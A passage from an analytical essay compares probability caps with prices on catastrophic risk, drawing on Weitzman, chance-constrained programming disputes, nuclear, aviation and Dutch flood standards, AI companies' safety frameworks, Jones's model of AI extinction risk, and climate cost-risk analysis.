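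This comparison is based on expected value, a standard that some defenders of caps reject. They could reply that the price allows 2.25 times the capped risk when there is most money to be made, which is what they wanted a cap to prevent. The calculation weakens the case for a cap among defenders who accept expected value as the goal and see the cap as a convenient way to pursue it. Those defenders also cannot say that a cap requires less knowledge than a price because, as Weitzman points out, choosing the right quantity takes the same information as choosing the right price.

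### When a cap would do better

Weitzman also identifies conditions that favour quantities. One is a sharp bend in the value of the good. For example, a little more pollution may make a river unfit for swimming, and a certain level of defence may be just enough to neutralise an attack. He imagines an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aeroplane flights. Ordering airlines to provide them would be inefficient, because some could do it more cheaply than others. But it would be better than offering a price per flight, which would leave the number of flights uncertain.

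Probability has no such bend if the harm is fixed. In the example, the cap would be better than the price only if each additional 1 in 10,000 of risk did at least $10 billion a year more harm than the one before. A regulator might find a bend by limiting something other than probability. If a system became dangerous only when more than a certain number of copies could work together, there would be a good argument for a cap on copies, as there is for the limit on pollution in the river, but not for a cap on the probability of catastrophe.

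A better argument for a probability cap comes from a complication that Weitzman puts in a footnote. The basic formula assumes that errors about the cost of safety are unrelated to errors about its value. If safety tends to be most valuable when it is also most expensive, a price encourages the developer to cut back on safety at the worst time. With S″ at zero, the corrected formula is

Δ = (σ² − 2σ_cs)/(2C″)

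where σ_cs is the covariance between the two errors. A cap is better if the covariance is more than half of σ².

AI could well be like this, because the abilities that make a system profitable may also make it more destructive. Suppose the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion if the project is disappointing and $300 trillion if it is lucrative. The average is still $200 trillion, but a price at that level now yields only $15 billion a year on average, while the cap still yields $20 billion. Even the best single price, $280 trillion, yields only about $17.9 billion. No policy could do better than the cap with these numbers, because 1 in 10,000 is the best level of risk for both projects. The cap is useful here because the regulator can't tell how bad each catastrophe would be. If it could, it could do equally well by charging a different price for each.

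In Weitzman's formula, a price can be disastrously worse than a quantity if the good's value curve bends very sharply, or if marginal cost is nearly flat and the value curve bends at all. A quantity can be disastrously worse than a price only under much narrower conditions. A planner who is unsure about both curves may therefore prefer a quantity, to avoid the worst mistakes. Weitzman also notes that a price is hard to use when inspectors can check whether a firm has met a standard but can't measure how far it is above or below. A safety team that can tell only whether a system passes would have the same difficulty.

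On the other hand, the case for a price gets stronger as the number of producers whose costs vary independently increases. Unlike a fixed quantity for each producer, a price leads those who can provide safety cheaply to provide more of it. A cap on the industry's total risk, with tradable shares, would achieve much of the same benefit, as moving risk between two projects did earlier.

### A dispute in operations research

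Operations researchers argued for years about whether a problem with a cap is the same as a problem with a penalty. *Chance-Constrained Equivalents of Some Stochastic Programming Problems* had shown that several kinds of problem in which the planner minimises expected loss have equivalents with limits on probability.

Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981), in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, thought that this equivalence was much less useful than it seemed. They compared caps with stochastic programming with recourse, in which the planner pays to correct problems after the uncertain event. For example, a refiner who runs short of heating oil might buy more at a higher price. Their argument builds on Garstka's distinction between mathematical and economic equivalence. Roughly, two models are mathematically equivalent if some cap in one and some penalty in the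 other lead to the same decision. Even then, a planner may not be able to use one in place of the other and learn the same things about costs and risks. Hogan and colleagues found that moving from recourse to caps lost much of the practical usefulness. They saw little evidence in published applications that people used caps with the necessary care, and called the method "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".

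Charnes and Cooper (1983), in *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"*, replied that their critics had condemned the whole method based on a simple, artificial example, and had analysed the example wrongly. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1984), in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response*, answered that the point was tangential and did not change their conclusions.

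The distinction between a cap and a price holds regardless of who was right about the example. A cap of 1 in 10,000 and a price of $200 trillion are mathematically equivalent for the developer's original project, but they lead to different decisions once the project becomes twice as productive. The developer also could not have known that $200 trillion was the matching price without first working out what it would do under the cap.

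A related argument concerned whether a planner with a cap could be described as maximising the expected value of some utility function. Besides the objection mentioned earlier, LaValle argued that Jagannathan's utility function had to be linear in one of its terms. Jagannathan's *Response* offered a counterexample and said that LaValle had relied on a wrongly stated result. Nau (1987), in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, went back over the exchange and used a numerical example to show how hard it is to explain the value of information when there is a cap. (In Blau's original example of information with negative value, perfect information was worth even less than a sample.)

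Arzac had already pointed out, for investors, that no utility function can represent a fixed cap, because the cap violates the continuity and independence axioms. An investor who accepts the axioms and cares only about expected wealth and the probability of ruin must maximize expected wealth minus a constant times the probability of ruin. The constant is the price of ruin, and it is the same at every level of risk. Arzac takes this result from the economist Harry Markowitz. The proof relies on mixing gambles, however. If all the available assets have normally distributed returns, such mixtures are not available, and the price can vary with the level of risk. A utility function may therefore reproduce the choices of a planner with a cap in a restricted set of problems, but not in all problems.

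Branda and Dupačová, in *Approximation and contamination bounds for probabilistic programs*, call caps and penalties complementary, because a planner can set a cap even without an accurate figure for the penalty. They cite András Prékopa, who recommended requiring high reliability and also penalizing whatever failures remain. The revised cap follows this advice by also subtracting expected deaths from benefits.

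Branda and Dupačová also solve a small numerical problem twice, once with a cap on the probability of a shortfall and once with a penalty proportional to its size. The two versions are not equivalent, because the cap doesn't limit how large a shortfall can be, but their solutions move together. With a 20% cap, the best plan costs about 9.4, and a penalty of 10 per unit leads to a plan that costs about 9.6. With a 0.1% cap, the best plan costs 13.58, and it takes a penalty of more than 100,000 per unit to reach the same cost. A planner who tightened the cap from 20% to 0.1% might not realise that this was like raising the penalty more than ten-thousandfold.

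### Is the multiplier a valuation?

Even in a well-behaved problem, a developer whose cap implies a λ of $200 trillion may not value avoiding a catastrophe at that amount, because it may have adopted the cap for another reason.

Economists often infer values from rules. In 1987 the US federal government allowed states to raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour. In *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone estimate that the states that raised it saved about 125,000 hours of travel for each additional death. At the average hourly wage, those hours are worth $1.54 million per death in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error of perhaps a third. In the published version, Ashenfelter and Greenstone reason that these states "must have valued" the hours more than the lives lost, so $1.54 million is an upper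 bound on the value they put on a life.

Even if the reasoning is right, it gives only a bound. To get an actual value, Ashenfelter and Greenstone had to model why some states were more likely than others to raise the limit. Their estimates were generally lower but very imprecise.

The reasoning could also be wrong. Legislators might have raised the limit because most drivers were ignoring the old one, or because they resented federal interference, without ever comparing hours with deaths. In that case, the 125,000 hours would only describe roads and traffic, and nobody would have chosen the price of $1.54 million. Similarly, suppose a doctor refuses to sell her patients' secrets to journalists, and the largest offer she has turned down is $50,000. Somebody could call this the least she thinks confidentiality is worth, but if she had been offered more and refused, the figure would be higher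 and her attitude to her patients would be the same. λ also depends on the offers, which is why it doubled when the developer's project became twice as productive.

A critic might reply that values are just patterns of choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that one can treat utilities as basic and derive from them what a person should prefer, or treat preferences as basic and derive the utilities. On the second approach, it doesn't matter whether the developer ever thought about $200 trillion, as long as its preferences fit that figure. But its preferences fit a different figure for each project, and no figure at all for the three releases at the start of this section. Since no utility function represents a fixed cap, λ is not the developer's valuation on either approach.

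The distinction between a cap and a price answers the charge that the developer secretly puts a price on catastrophe, but not the complaint of the people who lose by the cap. Patients who would have lived if the developer had released its system more widely have no reason to care whether it weighed their lives against the risk or followed a rule. Once somebody has calculated λ and shown it to the developer, the developer knowingly gives up more to avoid an expected death in one project than in another if it keeps the cap. A legislature that has seen the figures on hours and deaths is in a similar position when it next votes on the speed limit. They don't have to accept the figure as their valuation of a life, but they owe people a reason for accepting the trade.

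How much we can learn about the developer's values from λ depends on how the developer chose the cap. Arzac notes that supporters of chance constraints admit that the level chosen may depend on its cost in expected wealth. If the developer compared the benefits at many different caps, and settled on 1 in 10,000 because a lower cap would have sacrificed too much benefit, then λ is close to the value it placed on avoiding a catastrophe at the time. If it copied the number from another industry, λ is almost no evidence of its values.

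## How existing caps got their numbers

Few regulators seem to have chosen a cap by comparing benefits at different levels. Koessler and colleagues looked at limits in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other hazardous industries, and found three main methods. Some regulators started from risks people already accept, most seem to have copied a limit from another industry or country, and a few weighed costs against benefits. Any of these methods would give the developer a reason for its cap of 1 in 10,000, but the same methods can support caps thousands of times higher or lower.

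### Starting from everyday risks

In 1983 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a safety goal for reactors on a trial basis. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the existing risk of dying in other accidents. The US Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), a survey of safety limits by Sandia National Laboratories, puts the existing risk at that time at about 1 in 2,000 a year. The goal therefore limited the added risk to about 1 in 2 million a year.

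The 1 in 2,000 came from accident statistics. The 0.1% was the NRC's reading of its own principle that reactors should bring people "no significant additional risk to life and health", and other readings were available. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history of the goal, describes several proposals from the same few years:

- The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, suggested a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for an individual, 20 times as high as the NRC's.
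- Chauncy Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute suggested an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, roughly the risk of routine living, with a much lower target for designers.
- Two engineers at General Atomics offered a choice of limits on accidents with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. One would allow 100 eventual cancer deaths and the other 0.1.

All these people were considering the same technology, which would supply the same electricity, so differences in benefit cannot explain why their limits were so far apart.

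Tying a cap to background risk also makes it depend on things unrelated to the hazard. If safer cars halved the rate of accidental death, the NRC's formula would require reactors to be twice as safe, even though neither the reactors nor the need for electricity had changed.

British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The British safety authorities also looked at everyday activities such as driving. The survey for the Federal Railroad Administration puts the yearly risk of death from road travel at about 1 in 13,000, close to the British upper limit.

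But people choose to drive, and they benefit from it. The survey cites Starr's earlier conclusion that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times as high as involuntary ones. Somebody who considers living near a reactor involuntary could apply this factor to the risk of driving and arrive at a cap of 1 in 13 million. Both calculations start from the same everyday risk, so the result depends almost entirely on whether one makes this adjustment.

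Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour also began with an accident record. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency explains that large aircraft used to have about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and that failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these. New designs should do no worse, which means at most one such accident per 10 million hours. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* gives the remaining step. Engineers assume that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and divide the allowance equally among them:

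1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion

The European guidance says the figure of 100 is arbitrary. With 50 failure conditions, the cap would have been 2 in a billion, and an aircraft with 1,000 could meet the existing cap on each while having ten times the intended accident rate. The cap still has a rationale, because the total accident rate is what matters to passengers, and the intended total was based on experience. But regulators have since applied the cap to new kinds of aircraft. Vertical reports that the European agency planned to apply it to electric air taxis flying over crowded areas, which need not have 100 failure conditions.

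### Copying the number

Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in a million a year. The survey for the Federal Railroad Administration found this figure in Dutch rules for chemical plants, Malaysian rules for homes and schools, and American military rules for handling explosives, among others. Koessler and colleagues suspect that regulators arrived at it by reviewing one another's limits. If they copied it, their agreement is much weaker evidence for the number than if each had worked it out separately.

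A cap can also keep the same number when the event it limits is redefined as something much worse. In 1973, staff at the US Atomic Energy Commission suggested that a serious reactor accident should have a probability below 1 in a million per reactor-year. By "serious" they meant an accident that exposed people to more radiation than the rules on siting reactors allowed. According to the NRC history, exceeding those limits would not necessarily have had serious consequences. Three years later, the government's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also proposed 1 in a million, but it defined a serious accident as one with consequences like those of a mid-sized airliner crash.

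The rail survey also shows how limits get copied. The railway regulator had to decide how much risk to allow from trains carrying liquefied natural gas, and Sandia recommended adapting the limits in an American standard for gas plants. An expert committee had agreed on these limits, and they fell in the middle of the range that the survey had found, though that middle depends on which countries were included. Sandia rejected cost-benefit analysis, partly because it would put an economic value on a human life and partly because an approved activity could become unfavourable if economic conditions changed. A cap has both problems too, as the earlier examples showed.

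The developer could copy any of many existing caps for its own catastrophe, which would kill 10 million of the world's 8 billion people. The first two rows below are derived from limits on the risk to each person, assuming that everyone is equally likely to be a victim. The third treats a year of continuous operation as 8,760 flight-hours. The last two use formulas for accidents that kill many people, though this catastrophe is far larger than the accidents those formulas were written for.

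| Limit the developer copies | Resulting cap on the catastrophe, per year |
|---|---|
| British nuclear upper limit | 8 in 100 |
| US nuclear safety goal | 1 in 2,500 |
| Aviation, one failure condition | 1 in 114,000 |
| British transport of dangerous goods, upper limit | 1 in 100 million |
| Swiss hazardous plants, upper limit | 1 in 100 quadrillion |

The developer's cap of 1 in 10,000 falls within this range, but so would almost any other cap that anybody might propose.

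### Why limits for the same accident differ so much

The table applies upper limits from the survey for the Federal Railroad Administration to accidents that kill at least 1,000 people. The formulas in the last two rows limit F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. For the transport of dangerous goods past a British community, the risk is intolerable if F is above 0.1/N. For a Swiss plant, the limit is 0.001/N².

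| Where | What the limit covers | Formula | Limit for 1,000 deaths, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | A community near a transport route | 0.1/N | 1 in 10,000 |
| Hong Kong | A hazardous plant | 0.001/N | 1 in a million |
| Flanders | A hazardous plant | 0.01/N² | 1 in 100 million |
| Netherlands | A hazardous plant | 0.001/N² | 1 in a billion |
| Switzerland | A hazardous plant, or 100 metres of road tunnel | 0.001/N² | 1 in a billion |

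The strictest of these limits is 100,000 times lower than the loosest. Britain and Switzerland also have lower limits, below which they treat the risk as negligible. These are 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 billion. (Koessler and colleagues summarise the survey as giving a range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, but the British formula, 0.0001/N, gives 1 in 10 million.)

Much of the spread comes from the exponent on N. If the formula uses N, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare; if it uses N², it must be a hundred times as rare. Hong Kong and the Netherlands use the same constant, 0.001, but their limits differ by a factor of 10 for accidents that kill 10 people and by a factor of 1,000 for accidents that kill 1,000. The exponent expresses how much worse it is to lose many people at once than one at a time. Regulators can reasonably care about that,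 but they have not settled how much. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed an exponent of 1.2 for early deaths from reactor accidents. With that exponent, 1,000 deaths at once would count as about 4,000, compared with a million under an exponent of 2.

Some of the remaining difference comes from the unit each limit applies to, as it did for rockets. The Dutch limit on transporting dangerous goods applies to each kilometre of the route and is 1 in 100 million for 1,000 deaths. A 100-kilometre route with every kilometre at the limit could therefore carry a risk of 1 in a million.

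Benefit seems to explain very little of the spread, because none of the formulas includes it. Regulators may have considered it when they chose the constants. Britain, for example, might tolerate more risk from transport because ports and railways are hard to do without. But it is difficult to believe that chemical plants are a thousand times as useful in Hong Kong as in the Netherlands, or that a whole Swiss plant and 100 metres of tunnel are equally useful. Nuclear power gives a cleaner comparison because the reactors are much the same. The NRC's objective for core damage is at most 1 in 10,000 a year, while Finland and France set a limit of 1 in 100,000.

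According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, German regulators neither cap nor assess the frequency of accidents. They choose reference accidents and require enough distance between a plant and its neighbours to protect people from those accidents. They exclude larger accidents, such as the collapse of a tank. This approach replaces a sharp limit on probability with one on severity, and regulators still have to justify excluding an accident slightly worse than the reference case.

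### Letting the cap rise with the benefit

Shipping regulators have tried to account for economic benefit when setting limits. According to Koessler and colleagues, the regulators calculated the ratio of deaths to economic benefit in aviation, with benefit measured by company revenue, and then applied that ratio to ships. They chose aviation because it has good statistics and an excellent safety record. A ship that earns twice as much is then allowed twice the expected deaths.

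The developer could do the same. Suppose, for illustration, that the borrowed ratio is one expected death for every $40 million of benefit. The developer's original project brings in $40 billion a year at a risk of 1 in 10,000, or 1,000 expected deaths, so it exactly meets the ratio. The ratio allows a risk of 4 in 10,000 if the project turns out to be twice as productive, but only 1 in 160,000 if it turns out to be a quarter as productive. The developer would choose these same risks under a fixed price of $200 trillion per catastrophe.

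The match depends on the shape of the benefit curve, because the ratio sets the average benefit per expected death, while a price sets the benefit per expected death of the last bit of risk. The project whose benefit grows with the tenth root of the risk also brings in $40 billion at a risk of 1 in 10,000, so it meets the ratio. But its last bit of risk brings in only $4 million per expected death, and a developer using the ratio would have no reason to give up that risk.

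The shipping method at least offers a reason to allow one activity more risk than another. It doesn't show that aviation's ratio is the right one, because airlines might be safer than they need to be, or not safe enough. Revenue is also a poor measure of what AI might contribute, as Koessler and colleagues point out, because a company may earn little from a fundamental scientific advance.

The NRC's advisers proposed a similar comparison with coal. They estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours it generated. For the same amount of electricity, they suggested an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths from a nuclear plant and a goal of less than two. This compares the deaths caused by two ways of producing the same benefit. It gives a much better reason for a number than background risk does, although it would allow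 reactors to become more dangerous if coal did.

In 1982, the NRC also proposed that reactor owners consider safety improvements beyond its numerical guidelines if these cost less than $1,000 per person-rem of radiation dose avoided. (A person-rem is one rem, a unit of radiation dose, received by one person.) The Atomic Industrial Forum estimated that $100 per person-rem was equivalent to $1 million per life saved, which would put the NRC's figure at about $10 million. In 1983, however, the NRC limited the calculation mainly to plants that missed one of the safety goals. According to the NRC history, a plant that met them all needed no further cost-benefit analysis. At such a plant, an improvement that saved lives for much less than $10 million each could go unexamined.

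### Deriving a number for Dutch dikes

Dutch flood standards show what is needed to derive a cap from costs and damages. In 1953 a storm broke through the dikes in the south-western Netherlands and killed more than 1,800 people. The government set up the Delta Committee to decide how high the new dikes should be, and the mathematician David van Dantzig treated the choice of height as an economic problem in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956).

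A simple version of his model has a dike that costs k to raise by one metre. A flood would cause damage V. The yearly probability of a flood is P₀ now, and falls to P₀e^(−aX) if engineers raise the dike by X metres. With an interest rate r, a loss that recurs every year has a present value of the yearly loss divided by r. The total cost is therefore

kX + VP₀e^(−aX)/r

The first term grows as the dike gets higher and the second shrinks. The total is lowest where one more centimetre of dike costs exactly as much as the flood damage it prevents. At that height the yearly probability of a flood is

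P* = rk/(aV)

Suppose each metre costs €100 million and makes floods ten times as rare, so a is about 2.3. If the interest rate is 3% and a flood would cause €20 billion of damage, P* is about 1 in 15,000. If the dike protects farmland and a flood would cause only €200 million of damage, P* is about 1 in 150.

Threshold arbitrariness can be answered for this cap, because anyone who asks why it is 1 in 15,000 rather than 1 in 10,000 can look at the figures for costs and damages and dispute any of them. The cap also implies a sensible exchange rate between money and risk. At the best dike height, the cost of reducing the probability of a flood, per unit of probability, is exactly V, the damage a flood would do. This rate is the Lagrange multiplier, and it equals the loss because the cap was derived from the loss. If more houses are built behind the dike, V rises and the formula gives a lower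 cap.

The committee's analysis put the best flood probability for the most populous part of Holland at about 1 in 125,000 a year. But the committee recommended dikes that could withstand a water level expected once in 10,000 years, partly because a dike does not necessarily fail when the water reaches that level.

Since 2017 the Netherlands has set a separate flood standard for each stretch of dike, mostly between 1 in 300 and 1 in 100,000 a year. Many of these standards come from cost-benefit analysis. But the government also promises that nobody behind a dike will face a yearly risk of more than 1 in 100,000 of dying in a flood, and in some thinly populated places this requires a stricter standard than cost-benefit analysis would justify. An earlier proposal would have made every dike area ten times as safe. *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding*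 (Eijgenraam and colleagues, 2014) found that only three regions needed stricter standards, and that raising standards only there would save almost €8 billion compared with the earlier proposal.

An AI developer would struggle to use this method. Van Dantzig had decades of water-level records, and even he had to extrapolate well beyond them to estimate a flood expected once in many thousands of years. Nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes, or knows how much risk another $100 million of safety work would remove. The developer could still write down its guesses for k, a and V so that critics could dispute them.

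### People accept options, not risks

In *Acceptable Risk* (1981), the decision analysts Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues argued that the search for an acceptable level of risk starts from a mistake, because people accept options rather than risks alone. Each option has a risk, a cost and some benefits, and whether it is acceptable depends on what else is available.

For example, someone who drives to work at a yearly risk of 1 in 13,000 has accepted driving, perhaps because there is no other way to get there. The survey for the Federal Railroad Administration puts the yearly risk of travelling by train at 1 in 40,000. If a railway opened with trains as quick, cheap and convenient as the car, the same person might switch to the train and no longer think driving worth the risk, even though neither driving nor their attitude to danger had changed. A regulator who had set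 a limit of 1 in 13,000 based on this person's earlier driving would have mistaken a lack of alternatives for a tolerance of risk.

The same is true of the developer's releases. Releasing to the general public carries a risk of 9 in 100,000, saves 6,000 lives a year, and satisfies the cap. If the developer found a way to save the same 6,000 lives at a hundredth of the risk, the original plan would be indefensible, but the cap would still allow it. The cap might also forbid a slightly riskier release that was the only way to stop a pandemic.

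This criticism is more fundamental than the complaint that 1 in 10,000 is no better than 1 in 9,000, which suggests that regulators have failed to find the correct number. If Fischhoff and colleagues are right, no correct number exists, because the best level of risk changes whenever the options do. The Dutch formula fits their view fairly well. It gives the probability of flooding under the best available option, and a cheaper way of building dikes would lower that probability.

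A regulator could reply that it must write rules for decisions it will never see and cannot list everyone's options in advance. That is a practical reason to have some number, but it doesn't make the risk below that number acceptable. The British approach partly reflects this by requiring operators to look for cheap improvements even after they have met the upper limit.

### What AI developers have set instead

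AI developers have mostly avoided the question by not stating a probability. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks from their systems would be intolerable. They could define these thresholds by estimates of risk, by a system's capabilities, or by its safeguards, and most chose capabilities.

Some frameworks put a number on the harm but not on its likelihood. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, without setting a maximum probability for it. Others have relied on words for both. In 2018 Google said that where there was a material risk of harm, it would go ahead only if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Koessler and colleagues call this a very vague risk threshold. (It is closer to expected-value reasoning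 than to a cap.)

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, scored 12 companies against 65 criteria based on practice in other hazardous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and one of the most common gaps was the lack of a numerical limit on risk.

Ziosi and colleagues report that some companies treat a capability threshold as a tripwire that stops a system's release or development, while others respond with successive levels of safety and security measures. The second approach makes the change at the threshold less abrupt, since crossing it brings extra precautions instead of a ban. But neither approach measures how much risk remains just below the threshold. Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting these thresholds had mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and had paid little attention to how likely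 it was to do so. Without a probability, nobody can work out what a company gives up to avoid an expected death, or tell whether its threshold for biological weapons is stricter than its threshold for cyberattacks.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires more. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, companies must compare their risks with criteria for acceptance and leave a safety margin for errors in their estimates, which they often fail to do. But the Code does not set a number for these criteria. A company may report a risk as "moderate" or "critical", or as unlikely but with a high impact. It may also report a range of probabilities, though the Code's example leaves the figures blank, as "X-Y%". Each AI company still decides for itself how often catastrophic failures may happen, a decision that the regulator makes in American aviation.

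Many developers also measure marginal risk, the risk a release adds to some existing level. Some compare a new system with their own previous one, and others with what competitors have already released. This can hide a steady rise in total risk. If each new system adds half of t to the previous one's risk, then after ten systems the risk has risen by 5t, though no single release has added more than t. French transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require the new system to be at least as safe, which keeps the risk from rising. A marginal cap permits a small rise every time.

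### How much extinction risk could AI's benefits justify?

The economist Charles Jones has tried to calculate a tolerable level of AI risk directly from AI's benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), he asks how long a society should use AI before stopping, if consumption grows by 10% a year during that time but each year carries a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction.

The answer depends on how much people value being alive compared with what they consume. Jones uses the usual estimates of the value of a statistical life, which make a year of life worth about six times a year's consumption. Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption but carries a 1% chance of losing life, an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is larger than the expected loss, so the society should start using AI.

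It should stop when life has become worth ten times consumption, because the 1% risk then cancels out the 10% gain. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them, and life becomes more valuable by comparison. How fast this happens depends on the utility function, which describes how much good each level of consumption does. Economists summarise its shape with a number, γ (gamma). Every doubling of consumption does the same amount of good when γ is 1, but less good than the last when γ is higher.

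| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end, compared with the start | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

The society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction when γ is 1, but stops before the risk reaches one in 20 when γ is 2. The results differ because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. If life is worth 6 at the start and γ is 2, no amount of consumption can raise its value above 7, so even unlimited wealth would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most one in seven. When γ is 1, utility has no ceiling, and enough wealth could justify almost any risk.

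The decision to start using AI doesn't depend on γ. Since life is initially worth six times consumption, the society should start if the yearly risk is less than a sixth of the growth rate, or about 1.7%. At 2%, it should never start, whichever utility function it has. By the same reasoning, a yearly cap of 1 in 10,000 on the risk of extinction would be about right for a technology that raised growth by 0.06 percentage points a year, but far too strict for one that raised it by 10 points.

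Making AI safer can also increase the total risk the society should accept. If γ is 1 and the yearly risk falls from 1% to 0.5%, the society should use AI for 140 years instead of 40, and its total risk of extinction rises from 33% to 50%. No fixed cap on the total would be right in both cases.

Jones also considers AI that cures diseases, which makes γ matter much less, because people are then trading lives for lives. Suppose AI would cut everyone's yearly risk of death from 1% to 0.5%, and people discount the future by 1% a year. The value of a person's remaining life is proportional to 1 divided by the sum of the yearly death risk and the discount rate, so it rises by a third. A one-off extinction risk of up to 25% would then leave people no worse off on average, even if they got no richer.

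These figures are far higher than any regulatory cap, partly because the assumed benefits are enormous. They also give no weight to people who would have lived in later centuries. Counting those people would greatly reduce the acceptable risk of extinction for the same gains, by an amount that depends on how many there would be and how much their lives should count.

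## Replacing a climate cap with an explicit trade-off

Jones starts from AI's benefits and works out a tolerable risk. Some climate economists instead start from a cap that governments have already agreed on, work out the price on risk that it implies, and use that price in place of the cap.

Governments at a 2011 United Nations conference called for a "likely" chance of keeping global warming below 2 °C. The UN's climate panel defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%. In *Operationalizing climate targets under learning*, Neubersch, Held and Otto (2014) therefore read the target as a cap of 34% on the probability that warming will ever pass 2 °C. A planner then looks for the cheapest emissions cuts that satisfy this chance constraint. The main unknown is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air.

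A cap of 34% is far looser than anything regulators allow for reactors or aircraft, because a cap near zero would be ruinous or impossible. *Climate Targets under Uncertainty* (Schmidt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2011) cites an estimate that avoiding 2 °C of warming with certainty would take a carbon tax of more than $250 a tonne from 2040. The 2 °C limit is also partly a matter of convenience. *Cost Risk Analysis* (Held, 2020) explains that natural temperatures over hundreds of thousands of years would suggest a limit of 1.5 °C. Some faith that modern society can adapt raises this to 2 °C, which is also a round number.

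### When no policy meets the target

Suppose governments delay for so long that every remaining policy has more than a 34% chance of passing 2 °C. The chance constraint then forbids them all and gives no way to rank them. A planner who treats them as equally risky and picks the cheapest will make no emissions cuts.

New knowledge can cause the same trouble. Once scientists know climate sensitivity exactly, the probability that warming will pass 2 °C under a given policy is either zero or one. If sensitivity turns out to be too high, no policy can meet a target that had looked attainable.

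Schmidt and colleagues illustrate the problems with a planner who considers climate sensitivities of 2, 3 and 4 °C equally likely and caps the probability of exceeding the warming target at 50%. A lax policy keeps warming below the target only if sensitivity is 2, a moderate one if it is 2 or 3, and a strict one in all three cases. Suppose these policies cost 1, 2 and 6. Without further information, the planner chooses the moderate policy, at a risk of one in three and a cost of 2. If the planner learns the true sensitivity first, the cap requires whichever policy is just strict enough to meet the target, and the average cost rises to 3. As in Blau's example, the information has negative value.

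The planner could instead apply the cap to the average risk across the three possible discoveries. The cheapest plan is then to meet the target if sensitivity is 2 or 3, and to make no cuts if it is 4. The average risk is one in three, so the cap allows this plan, even though the planner would give up on the target after learning that the climate is at its most dangerous.

### From a constraint to a penalty

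Schmidt and colleagues proposed replacing the constraint with a penalty proportional to the probability of passing 2 °C, an approach they called cost-risk analysis. Neubersch and colleagues found a flaw when they tried this in MIND, a model of the world economy with an energy sector and a simple climate. A penalty that depends only on whether warming passes 2 °C is the same at 2.1 °C as at 4 °C. If a planner learns that staying below 2 °C would cost more than the penalty, the best policy is to abandon all emissions cuts.

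To see why, suppose that warming will reach 4 °C without emissions cuts, that there is no uncertainty, and that holding warming to T degrees costs (4 − T)². The table compares a flat penalty of 5 for any warming above 2 °C with a penalty of 5 for each degree above 2 °C.

| Warming | Cost of cuts | Cost plus flat penalty | Cost plus rising penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 °C | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
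| 2.1 °C | 3.61 | 8.61 | 4.11 |
| 3.0 °C | 1.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.0 °C | 0 | 5.00 | 10.00 |

Both penalties make 2 °C the best choice. But if delay makes 2.1 °C the lowest warming still possible, the best choice becomes 4 °C under the flat penalty and 2.1 °C under the rising one.

Neubersch and colleagues exclude the first response with their Axiom of Sacrifice Inhibition. If the planner overshoots the best emissions budget, the new best budget should rise by only the amount of the overshoot. This holds if cost plus penalty has a single low point, because moving further from that point then always makes things worse. In the leading climate models costs are convex, meaning each further cut costs at least as much as the last. If the penalty is also convex, so is the total, and it cannot have a second low point. A concave penalty, which adds less for each further degree, can create one at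 high emissions, where the planner gives up. A straight line is the mildest penalty that prevents this for every convex cost curve, so Neubersch and colleagues used one.

Their planner maximises

W = Σₜ Σₛ pₛ [U(t, s) − βR(T(t, s))] e^(−δt)

where R(T) is T − 2 if warming is above 2 °C and zero otherwise. Each s is a possible value of climate sensitivity and pₛ is its probability. U is the welfare that people get from consumption in year t, T is the warming in that year, and δ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. Ten years at 2.5 °C count as five degree-years of overshoot, before discounting. The weight β turns degree-years into lost welfare.

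The target enters only through β:

1. Choose the penalty R, which is zero up to 2 °C and rises with the overshoot.
2. Assuming that nobody will learn anything new, adjust β until the best policy stays below 2 °C with a probability of exactly 66%.
3. Keep that β when circumstances change, and find the best policy again.

Every policy now has a score, including those that miss the target. The formula is also a form of expected utility, so free information can never make the planner worse off.

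### What the penalty recommends

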